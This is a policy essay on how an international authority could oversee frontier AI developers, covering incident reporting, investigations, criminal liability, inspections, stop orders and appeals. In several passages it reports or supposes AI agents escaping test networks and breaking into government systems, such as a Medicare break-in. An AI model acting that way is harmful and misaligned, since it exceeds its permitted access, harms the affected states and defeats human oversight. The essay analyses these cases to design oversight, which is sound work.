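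The state where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. The states that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft can take part. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a state that lost many citizens can send an expert, who may visit the scene, see the facts the lead state releases and receive the final report. The lead state should publish that report within twelve months if possible. ICAO's *Fact Sheet Accident Investigation* adds that a lead state that can't do so must make a public statement on each anniversary of the accident.

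This arrangement would be very good for C, which has little chance of running a criminal investigation into a company in A. Under aviation's rules, C would lead the safety investigation because the break-in happened there, and A would take part as the state of design. A's government would also find it easier to cooperate, since the inquiry couldn't lead to one of its citizens being imprisoned abroad.

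The analogy with aviation fails for evidence, because wreckage usually lies where the plane came down, while most of the evidence of an AI break-in is on the developer's computers. An AI treaty would therefore have to require A to obtain the logs and share them with C. Twelve months is also a long time when the developer may release its next model in three, so the 30 days normally allowed for aviation's preliminary report would be a better deadline for AI.

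A safety investigation that assigns no blame doesn't prevent a separate criminal prosecution. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris, killing 113 people, and French safety investigators traced the crash to a metal strip that had fallen off a Continental Airlines plane. A French court convicted Continental and one of its mechanics of involuntary manslaughter in 2010, but an appeals court overturned both convictions two years later.

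### Immunity for incident reports

No investigation can start until someone reports the incident, and OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in twelve weeks after it happened. Any company that could face a fine has a reason to wait for legal review before reporting, though fear of punishment may not explain OpenAI's delay.

American pilots have had partial immunity from penalties since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, although the aviation regulator can still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA runs the scheme because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them.

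A similar rule for AI could apply to developers that reported a break-in within 72 hours. They would pay no fine for the failure that caused it, and prosecutors couldn't use the report as evidence. Prosecutors could still use logs and messages that existed independently of the report, because otherwise a developer could make damaging evidence unusable by attaching it to a report. The authority would probably hear about more escapes, and sooner, including near misses that nobody outside the company would have noticed.

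But immunity for reporting escapes could also shield negligence. A developer might test dangerous agents carelessly, report every escape on time and never face a penalty. Pilots have a reason for care that AI companies lack, because an accident would usually endanger them too.

Immunity normally doesn't cover gross negligence or wilful acts, which stay punishable. The EU's aviation rules, for instance, withdraw protection from people who act wilfully or show a severe disregard for an obvious risk. Under a similar rule, a developer that ran hacking agents with weak safeguards after two earlier escapes would have trouble claiming immunity for the third.

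This answer deals with the worst abuses, but a company that suspects it was grossly negligent has the strongest reason to keep quiet, and it wouldn't know whether it had immunity until after it had reported. A better rule would protect the report itself in every case, so that reporting never made the developer's position worse. The exemption from fines could be narrower, covering only ordinary negligence and only a first incident of its kind. The penalty for hiding an incident should be larger than the penalty for the incident itself. C should also keep its claim for the cost of repairing its systems, because compensation isn't a punishment.

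### When a fine counts as criminal

Governments can't escape the safeguards of criminal law by calling a penalty administrative. Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, anyone facing a criminal charge has the right to a fair hearing by an independent court. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) sets out three tests for deciding what is criminal. They come from a 1976 case brought by Dutch soldiers, the first of whom was named Engel:

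- **Classification.** If national law calls the offence criminal, that settles it. If national law calls it something else, the court looks further.
- **Nature of the offence.** The court asks, among other things, whether the rule binds people generally or only a special group, and whether its purpose is to punish and deter.
- **Severity.** The court looks at the maximum penalty that the person risked.

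Either the nature of the offence or the severity of the penalty can be enough to make a charge criminal.

The European Court of Human Rights, in *Affaire A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011), applied these tests to a company. Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini €6 million for fixing the prices of diabetes tests. Italian law treated the fine as administrative, and nobody could go to prison for not paying it. The court still held that the fine was criminal in nature, because it was large and was meant to punish the company and deter it from doing it again.

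For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine would be €600 million, a hundred times Menarini's fine. A penalty of that size from an international authority would almost certainly count as criminal too.

Some measures against AI developers may fall outside criminal law. The European Court of Human Rights has treated striking a lawyer off the register as professional discipline, so withdrawing a developer's licence might not be criminal either. Preventive measures such as police supervision also fall outside criminal law, and a pause while a developer repairs its safeguards looks similar. But the court has accepted that demolishing a house built without permission can be a penalty, so an order to delete a model trained without a licence could be one too.

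Menarini still lost its case, by six votes to one. The court ruled that an administrative authority may impose a criminal fine if the company can then challenge it in a court with full power of review, including the power to change the decision on both the facts and the law. Berrisch (2014) notes that the EU's Court of Justice used essentially the same reasoning in *Schindler*, another competition case.

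The Italian courts had partly described their own review as "weak", and said they couldn't replace the authority's technical judgment with their own. The majority looked at what the judges had done, which included checking the technical assessments and whether the fine was proportionate. Judge András Sajó said he voted with the majority because of these facts, and that the Italian legal rules had worried him.

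Engineers at an AI authority could therefore decide on a fine first, but a court would have to be able to re-examine their findings, including that a model was dangerous. European states couldn't avoid this requirement by giving an international body the power to fine, because they remain responsible for protecting Convention rights when they transfer powers. They would have to accept an international court or let national courts overrule the authority's fines. An authority that could only order repairs and pauses would still need some form of appeal, but its members would have to accept less.

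### Must an engineer answer?

Oversight depends on developers handing over information, but criminal suspects may refuse to incriminate themselves. The conflict came up in Italy when Consob, the securities regulator, fined a man €300,000 for insider dealing. It fined him another €50,000 for failing to cooperate, because he had repeatedly postponed a hearing and then declined to answer questions.

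The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-481/19* (2021) that a regulator may not punish a person for refusing to give answers that could establish his guilt of an offence with criminal-type penalties. He still can't refuse to attend a hearing or keep delaying it. The court distinguished this protection from the rules in competition cases, where companies may have to supply information that a regulator later uses against them. De Vries examines this difference critically in *Recent Developments Concerning the Right to Silence and Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*. American law similarly gives the right against self-incrimination to employees but not to companies.

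Companies have a weaker right to silence than people, which helps AI oversight. An authority could require a developer to hand over its test results and explain them, even if doing so led to a fine. It would have to be more careful when questioning the engineer who ran the tests. eucrim's *CJEU Delivers Landmark Judgment on Right to Silence in Administrative Punitive Proceedings* points out that the right to silence also applies when prosecutors could later use the answers in a criminal case.

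In Britain's Guinness affair, government inspectors investigating a takeover had the power to make the company's former chief executive, Ernest Saunders, answer their questions, and prosecutors then read his answers to a jury. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had made his trial unfair. An AI authority could avoid the problem by promising engineers that nobody would use their compelled answers to prosecute them, but few engineers would believe the promise if the authority were also the prosecutor.

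A regulator and a prosecutor can still pursue the same person separately. A former vice-chairman of a Portuguese bank received a suspended prison sentence for market manipulation and a €480,000 fine from the securities regulator. In July 2026 the European Court of Human Rights found, by fifteen votes to two, that this didn't breach his right not to be tried twice. Bär & Karrer's *European Court of Human Rights Refines Ne Bis in Idem Principle* (2026) explains that the proceedings protected different interests and were coordinated, and that the total penalty was proportionate. One dissenting judge objected that the majority had turned a ban on second prosecutions into a mere limit on the combined punishment.

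The right in that case covers only repeated proceedings within one state, so an AI treaty would need its own rule for when the authority fines an executive and state A prosecutes her. The rule could require the authority and state A to share evidence, apart from compelled answers, and to count the first penalty towards the second, as with two fines.

### Criminal law as a national backstop

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves all prosecutions to states, so its inspectors cannot charge anybody. Under Article VII, each member must ban people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and must make violations a crime. It must also apply this criminal law to its own nationals abroad.

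For AI, this would require A to make it a crime to train a frontier model in secret. If an engineer from A moved to a country outside the treaty to do it, A could still prosecute him when he came home. A would lose the freedom to keep such conduct legal, but its own police, prosecutors and courts would handle every case, so it would give up much less authority than it would by joining an international criminal court.

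The crimes would need narrow definitions. American prosecutors once used the chemical weapons law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door knob of a woman having an affair with her husband. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction, finding that Congress hadn't clearly intended the law to cover such a local crime. A law against "creating dangerous AI" could catch a student who removed the safeguards from a small public model.

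The best candidates for AI crimes are acts that people commit knowingly and that leave records: secret training, lying to the authority, destroying an agent's logs, or ignoring an order to pause. A jury could decide such a case without judging whether a safety test was good enough. US law already treats wilful violations of export controls this way, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, so an Anthropic executive who had knowingly defied the June 2026 order would have risked prison, assuming the order was lawful.

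In 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari called for prison sentences for technology executives who fail to guard against fake human profiles on their platforms. The argument for personal liability is fairly strong where the financial rewards are huge. A company may think it worth paying a fine of 3% of turnover to release its model first. Its shareholders bear that fine, but its chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

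Existing laws offer two different models for holding executives criminally liable. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He had left sanitation to his staff, but the law made him responsible because he had the authority to fix the problem, and he was fined $250. In 2016 Britain created a crime for senior bankers whose reckless decisions cause their bank to fail, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors brought no cases under it in its first eight years, perhaps because they would have to prove both that the banker knew the risk and that the decision caused the collapse.

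For AI, liability like Park's would be easy to prove but unfair if it led to prison, since a chief executive can't check every test. Britain's approach is fairer but might never produce a conviction. A more practical rule would require a named executive to sign each safety report and make it a crime to knowingly sign a false one. US law has treated financial reports this way since 2002. The threat of prison should be limited to such lies, because engineers who fear it for honest mistakes will write less down and report fewer incidents.

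Governments could also use personal liability against foreign companies. C might arrest a visiting executive to put pressure on A in an unrelated dispute. A treaty could reduce that risk by giving A the first chance to prosecute its own nationals and requiring it either to bring the case to its prosecutors or to extradite the suspect. A's prosecutors might still decide not to charge the head of the country's leading AI company.

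## Inspection, binding orders and appeal

An authority that leaves prosecution to states still has to find out what developers are doing, and someone has to be able to stop them. Suppose the developer in state A uses a data centre in state B, and A, B and C have joined an authority that shares power with national regulators. The authority's inspectors discover that the developer is testing hacking agents on a network from which they could reach the internet. Stopping the tests would take several steps, each requiring someone's consent.

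| Step | Who acts | What consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The developer reports its plans to A's regulator, which passes them on to the authority | A's ratification, and a statute in A that binds the developer |
| Inspection | The authority's inspectors, with an escort from B | B's ratification, then the owner's permission or a warrant |
| Finding | The authority | None beyond the treaty |
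| Stop order | A's regulator at the authority's demand, or the authority itself | A statute in A that makes the order binding |
| Refusal by the developer | A's courts and police | None from abroad |
| Sanction on A, if A protects the developer | The other members | Each member's own decision, unless the treaty makes it a duty |
| Appeal | Independent judges | Acceptance of their jurisdiction, which states could give when they join |

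Declarations come before inspections because inspectors need something to check. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the British government declares certain chemical plants every year, according to its energy department, DESNZ. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, then inspects some of those plants. An AI developer could similarly declare where it planned to train models, how much compute it would use and how it would isolate its tests.

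The treaty would also have to define carefully which incidents developers must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a break-in that might not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines partly solve this by also counting serious cybersecurity breaches.

### Nuclear safeguards and the "IAEA for AI"

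The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for AI inspections. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would eventually need something similar. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, pointed out that countries had governed global risks before, including nuclear weapons. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for independent verification (WAM, *UN calls on countries hosting AI technologies, supply chains to work together*, 2026). A column in The Korea Times argued that voluntary pledges should lead to binding rules and an international enforcement body.

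The IAEA can inspect nuclear material, but it can't license a reactor, shut one down or fine its owner. Countries that promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors then check the records, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They normally give 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice elsewhere.

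After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours to see another building on a site they are already inspecting. But the protocol applies only to states that accept it. North Korea never did, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

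North Korea also showed what happens when a state refuses an inspection. In early 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported this to the UN Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate. The Council didn't impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

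An AI inspector would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector in at least one respect, because chips look the same after a training run as before it. Plutonium stays radioactive for thousands of years, and tiny traces of it can reveal a secret plant. An AI inspector who arrives a week after a training run has to rely on the developer's logs. An "IAEA for AI" would therefore need continuous monitoring, or logs that the developer couldn't alter.

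### Challenge inspections of chemical weapons sites

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention should first try to settle doubts about each other by consultation, but *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* still gives any member the right to demand a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The other member may not refuse. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, calls this the most significant part of the convention.

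With the shortest permitted notice, an inspection would go like this:

| Hours since the state received notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors arrive in the country |
| 24 at the latest | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 at the latest | The state brings the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| 120 at the latest | The inspectors get inside |
| Up to 84 more | They inspect, unless the state agrees to a longer visit |

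The two sides can spend most of those five days arguing about the site's boundary and how much the inspectors may see.

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a challenge inspection only within 12 hours and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking requires three-quarters of the whole council, or 31 votes, so a state can't stop an inspection with the support of only a few powerful allies.

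There is no public record of a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997, although members have made serious accusations. In DESNZ's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops and asked that the OPCW identify those responsible.

States probably avoid challenge inspections because the accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence, an inspection that finds nothing would help the accused, and the accused could demand an inspection in return. According to UNIDIR (2023), a UN research institute, the OPCW has dealt with most shortcomings more quietly, through informal clarification, technical help and council decisions that set targets. States may be readier to answer informal requests for clarification because a challenge inspection is possible.

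An AI authority should have the right to make surprise inspections but rely mainly on routine and random ones, which don't imply wrongdoing. It would also need a much shorter timetable, because an engineer can delete an agent's logs in minutes. A preservation order should take effect as soon as the state receives notice.

### Warrants and trade secrets

B consents to inspectors on its territory by ratifying a treaty, but the owner of the data centre also has rights. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted on warrants when an owner refuses entry. A routine visit to a declared plant then requires an administrative warrant, which officials can usually get by showing that they chose the plant under a neutral plan. A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause, so a foreign government that requested the inspection might have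 to let an American judge see its evidence.

The US law that carries out the convention also lets the president refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A similar rule on samples could work in an AI treaty, because the authority's experts could test a model at the developer's own offices. The president's power to refuse is a bigger problem, since inspecting almost any frontier laboratory could be considered a threat to national security.

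Other countries have made entry quicker. Australia's chemical weapons law allows warrants by telephone and makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment (Australian Government, 1994). In EU competition cases, national police help the European Commission's inspectors if a company resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the search isn't arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the Commission needs it. This rule would suit an AI authority because an owner couldn't use the warrant hearing to dispute whether its model was dangerous.

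Companies also worry that inspectors will learn their secrets. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* says that the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidential information has the same legal force as its main text. "Managed access" also lets states cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers, as long as they try to satisfy the inspectors another way. Logging off computers may not matter much in a chemical plant, but in an AI laboratory it would hide most of the evidence. An AI treaty should therefore let inspectors read files on the developer's machines but forbid them to take copies.

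### What inspectors would look at

At the data centre in B, inspectors could check the chips' serial numbers against a register and look at the cables between the chips to see how many chips could work on one job. They could also check whether the electricity bills and workload records matched the declared training run.

At the developer's offices in A, inspectors would want the training code, test results, agents' logs, and messages from staff who had raised concerns. For the hacking tests, the most important evidence would be the settings of the test network. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models.

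Inspectors also need to know that the model they test is the one the developer is using. They could compute a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint was different on the next visit, the developer would have to explain why. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, so inspectors could take it with them. But they couldn't use it to detect a second model the developer had never declared.

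### From a finding to an order

International inspectors often do not assign blame. The International Peace Institute (2017) explains that the OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria had no mandate to identify who had used chemical weapons. This limit wouldn't hinder an AI authority much at first, because it could establish that a test network is unsafe without deciding who is at fault.

The authority could give the developer two weeks to correct a minor problem, but the hacking tests would have to stop at once. After *NRDC v. EPA*, an order from the authority would probably bind an American company only through a statute. That statute could require A's regulator to issue a matching order within a few hours.

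The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed how fast a national order can work, but also why developers need safeguards. War on the Rocks noted that it was still unclear whether anyone independent had validated the claims about the models or whether Anthropic had enough recourse. *Check Before Launch*, a proposal for mandatory testing from the American think tank Third Way, would make decisions to block a model time-limited and reversible where possible.

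If the developer refuses, A can fine it and a court in A can punish its managers for contempt. B can also stop the tests because it controls the building and the electricity supply. The authority should therefore send its order to both states, so that B can act even if A protects its company. The developer might still copy the model to a data centre in A and continue the tests there.

The authority would then have to put pressure on A itself. Existing sanctions for this are weak. In 2021, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights after the organisation's investigators blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks. Losing its votes didn't make the Assad government admit anything. In October 2026, nearly two years after that government fell, the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the return of Syria's rights.

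The OPCW can also refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, as UNIDIR explains. But the United States and China, the states most likely to be protecting a frontier developer, can veto the Council's sanctions. In practice, the strongest peaceful sanction would be for other members to restrict trade in chips and models.

### The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the most detailed text for an AI treaty, goes well beyond trade restrictions. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The drafters say they aren't policymakers or well versed in international law, and they call many of their numbers guesses.

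The treaty would ban superintelligence and create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), with a conference of all members, an Executive Council and a technical staff.

| Task | The agency | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reviews declared runs, asks for copies of the models, and can order a pause | Ban runs above the limit and report smaller ones in advance |
| Chips | Monitors declared sites and watches transfers | Move every large cluster to a declared site within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days |
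| Research | Could interview researchers and place auditors in risky organisations | Ban work on forbidden topics |
| Intelligence | Receives reports from states and whistleblowers | Gather intelligence with satellites and other means, and offer whistleblowers asylum |
| Violations | Can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and call for sanctions | Impose sanctions, and as a last resort use force |

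States would have to ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twelfth of what the earlier example model needed. They would also have to ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, because many of those models were already public and nobody could take them back. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to be reported to the agency in advance. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend its review as often as it liked.

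The rules on chips support the limits on training. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 990 × 10¹² FLOP per second. If someone kept 16 of them outside the system and ran them at 40% of their top speed, reaching the training limit would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds, or about five years

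A hundred such groups could do it in 18 days if they managed to work together, though linking them would itself break the rules. The drafters would therefore also have states watch chip sales.

The Executive Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none would have a veto. The council could approve a challenge inspection anywhere in a member state's territory with eight votes, up to 20 times a year in each country. The state would have to open the site within 24 hours, far sooner than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the draft makes an inspection easier to prevent, because the accuser would need eight votes to start one, whereas at the OPCW an inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it.

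The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, which could cause delays. The OPCW mostly avoids such delays by giving members the names of proposed inspectors in advance and, under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, 30 days to respond. The draft calls for similar lists but should also forbid a state from objecting to an inspector once it knows an inspection is coming.

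The agency's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, and the council would have to approve the change within 30 days for it to last. This is a sensible way to deal with outdated thresholds, but it would give one official a great deal of power over a large industry for a month.

A related paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until it can be made safe. It acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

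### Force against violators and non-members

The most controversial part of the draft is Article XII, on "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that anyone, including a non-member, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or bomb the data centre. Members would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first unless the matter was urgent, keep the action proportionate, and publish their reasons. The target's allies within the treaty could not retaliate, and the council would review the action only afterwards.

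The drafters point out that states already sabotage and attack foreign facilities without a treaty. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The drafters argue that written conditions for such actions would make misuse less likely and potential violators more afraid of breaking the rules.

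The legal basis for using force to stop a training run is weak. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and although many governments accept a right to strike first against an imminent attack, a training run falls far short of one. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so members of an AI treaty couldn't give each other a right to bomb a country that never joined.

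The evidence might also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Under the draft, one government could decide that a foreign data centre was a threat and destroy it before the council examined the evidence. The definitions make this more likely, because any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that broke the limit to train a medical model could be treated as a threat to everyone's survival, although the council could exempt medical projects in advance by a two-thirds vote.

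Force would be least useful against the countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and nobody could safely bomb a data centre in either. The threat would be more credible against a smaller state, but banks and hospitals there might depend on the targeted data centre.

The case for Article XII depends mainly on how dangerous one thinks the banned training would be. If a single superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, waiting for a council vote might be worse than acting on bad intelligence. Someone who sees a 1% risk that any particular violation would lead to that outcome should worry more about starting a war. An authority meant to attract governments with either view should leave force to the Security Council, even though vetoes will often prevent the Council from acting.

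The rules on withdrawal might also discourage states from joining. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and either disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or put them under the agency's control. This closes the loophole of leaving just before a large training run, but a government would have to give up a huge industry to regain the authority it gave up by joining.

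### Who checks the authority?

Under the draft treaty, a developer couldn't challenge the agency in any court. Member states could raise disputes with the Executive Council, which would also have approved the inspections and called for the sanctions. A developer's complaint would be heard only if its government raised it.

National courts usually can't help either, because international organisations have immunity from lawsuits. Without it, judges in the host country could end up controlling the organisation, but immunity can also leave people with no remedy. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 10,000 people died. An American appeals court ruled in 2016 that victims couldn't sue the UN. A developer might similarly have no remedy if the authority's inspectors leaked its model weights.

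The US Supreme Court narrowed this protection in 2019 by ruling that many organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have, so people can sue them in the United States over some commercial activities. A stop order is closer to government regulation than to commerce, so this exception probably wouldn't help a developer challenge one. In Europe, courts consider whether the person suing has a reasonable alternative to a national court, a test the European Court of Human Rights set out in *Waite and Kennedy* (1999). An authority with a fair court of its own would therefore find it easier to keep its immunity.

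The Seabed Disputes Chamber is a useful precedent because mining companies can bring cases there against the International Seabed Authority. Its eleven judges can decide whether the authority broke a contract or misused its powers, but they can't replace the authority's judgment with their own or strike down its rules. Such limited review would be reasonable for most technical decisions about AI, but not for large fines, where *Menarini* requires a fuller review.

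EU courts have wider powers. A company normally has two months to challenge a Commission decision, and the judges can annul it. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. For a suspension, the company must show an arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the judges also weigh the other interests involved.

Even the emergency procedure can be slow. In June 2004, Microsoft asked the court to suspend a Commission order to share technical information with competitors and sell a version of Windows without its media player. The Commission agreed not to enforce the order while the court's president considered the request, which he refused six months later. The final judgment came in September 2007. A stop order would be pointless if a developer could keep testing hacking agents for six months while a judge considered its request to suspend the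 order.

States also can't avoid judicial review just by giving a decision to an international body. In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and an EU regulation froze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because he hadn't had a fair chance to defend himself. The judges reviewed the European law that carried out the UN's decision, not the decision itself.

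An AI authority could face the same problem. If a developer had no fair way to appeal a stop order, a European court might strike down the national measures that enforced it. But the *Kadi* judgment also gives the authority some room to act quickly. The judges accepted that officials could freeze a person's assets without warning, since he could otherwise move the money first, but they had to give him the reasons afterwards so that he could challenge them.

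### An appeal that works within hours

The best body to hear appeals against a stop order would be a small international court attached to the authority, with one judge always on call and technical experts to advise. The developer would receive written reasons with the order, which would take effect immediately. If the developer appealed, the judge on call would have 24 hours to decide whether the order was plainly unlawful or broader than necessary. The judge could narrow the order, for example by letting training continue while hacking tests remained suspended.

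The judge shouldn't try to settle in a single day whether the model was dangerous. Like the containment order, a stop order would lapse after seven days unless a panel extended it. For a stop order, the panel would be three judges who had heard both sides. The authority shouldn't be able to renew a lapsed order without new evidence, since it could otherwise shut a company down one week at a time. The court could examine all the facts later and award compensation if the authority had made a serious mistake.

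This favours the authority during the first day, but a mistaken order usually does limited damage. Even if the order stopped all its work, a developer renting 100,000 chips would lose about $4.8 million in 24 hours. If a judge wrongly lifted the order, an agent could break into C's government system that night. The case for favouring the authority is weaker when an order takes a popular model away from millions of customers, so the judge should examine those orders more closely.

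The international court should decide whether an order was justified, and national courts should decide only whether their own officials carried it out lawfully, such as whether the police searched an engineer's home without a warrant. A's courts could be just as fast as the international court, since American judges sometimes issue emergency orders within a day. But they might be too sympathetic to a national champion, and B's courts could reach the opposite conclusion about the same tests.

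Some governments will refuse to let foreign judges make the final decision about their companies. As a compromise, A could choose one of the three judges who decide on an extension, as long as it couldn't block the other two. Members would also need to pay into a compensation fund beforehand, because a developer that wins its case can't easily seize the assets of an organisation with immunity.

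## Which states would have to cede power

The United States and China would cede the most power to an AI authority, because nearly all the leading developers have their headquarters there. But the authority would also depend on things other countries control, such as chip factories, data centres and customers.

### What each group would give up

| Group | Exclusive authority | Concurrent authority | Certification of states |
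|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts of leading developers: the United States and China | The decision on whether their own companies may train and release a model | The last word, since the authority could stop a company that the home regulator had cleared | The freedom to regulate weakly without losing trade |
| Suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment: Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | The decision on who may buy equipment for frontier training | Sole control over export licences, since the authority could also block a sale | The freedom to sell to uncertified states |
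| Hosts of large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Ireland | The decision on which frontier training runs may take place on their territory | The freedom to keep inspectors out and ignore a foreign stop order | The freedom to rent computers to unlicensed developers |
| States with only market access, such as Kenya and Chile | The power to set their own safety rules for frontier models | Sole control over orders and fines against a developer's local business | The freedom to buy AI services from uncertified states |

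The row on suppliers assumes that the treaty covers chips as well as models.

The United States is also a chip supplier and a data centre host, since its companies design most of the advanced chips and own many of the largest data centres. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) estimates, using data from October 2025, that American computing power was equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined.

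An exclusive authority would take away a power that the US government used in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Kenya would lose much less because it has no leading developer to license, and it would gain a vote on what American and Chinese companies may do. Small states therefore have good reason to support the strongest design, but their support is little evidence that large states will accept it.

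An exclusive international authority would take over much of the European Commission's power over general-purpose models, so the EU would cede more than most states without a leading developer.

Countries that host data centres would mainly worry about losing business to each other. Chinese firms have got around American chip controls by renting computing capacity abroad, as the journalist Sebastian Mallaby argued in a column summarised in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026). If Malaysia joined the authority and turned away unlicensed customers, those customers could rent capacity in a neighbouring country that had stayed out. Host countries would therefore probably want to join at the same time as their competitors.

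### Chips in return for membership

Access to chips is the most concrete reward anyone has proposed for joining. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would monitor how states regulate frontier developers. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would forbid exporting advanced chips to any state without a certified regulatory system. Members would start by registering each chip under a unique number, and later add random audits and on-chip security features.

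The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain, promising access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Belfield thinks chips could be easier to control than nuclear goods because so few companies make them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between six and 59 manufacturers.

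Several countries would have supplies to withhold. Trager lists Dutch lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), German optical equipment, South Korean memory chips, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan.

But the United States already has a large share of this power. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced lithography machine to China. If the Netherlands gave its export licensing to an international authority, the United States would lose influence too. Suppliers would also hesitate to use chips as leverage against the United States, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on it for their defence. The offer of chips could persuade Brazil or the United Arab Emirates to join, but it is a weak incentive for the United States, which designs most of them.

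China could retaliate against suppliers. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, so a dispute over the most advanced ones could be much worse.

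Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but isn't a member of the UN, so a treaty open only to UN members would leave it out. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". Certification could work the same way, since the certifying body would assess jurisdictions. Beijing would find it harder to accept an authority that could give orders inside Taiwan, because the treaty would have to specify whose consent made those orders lawful.

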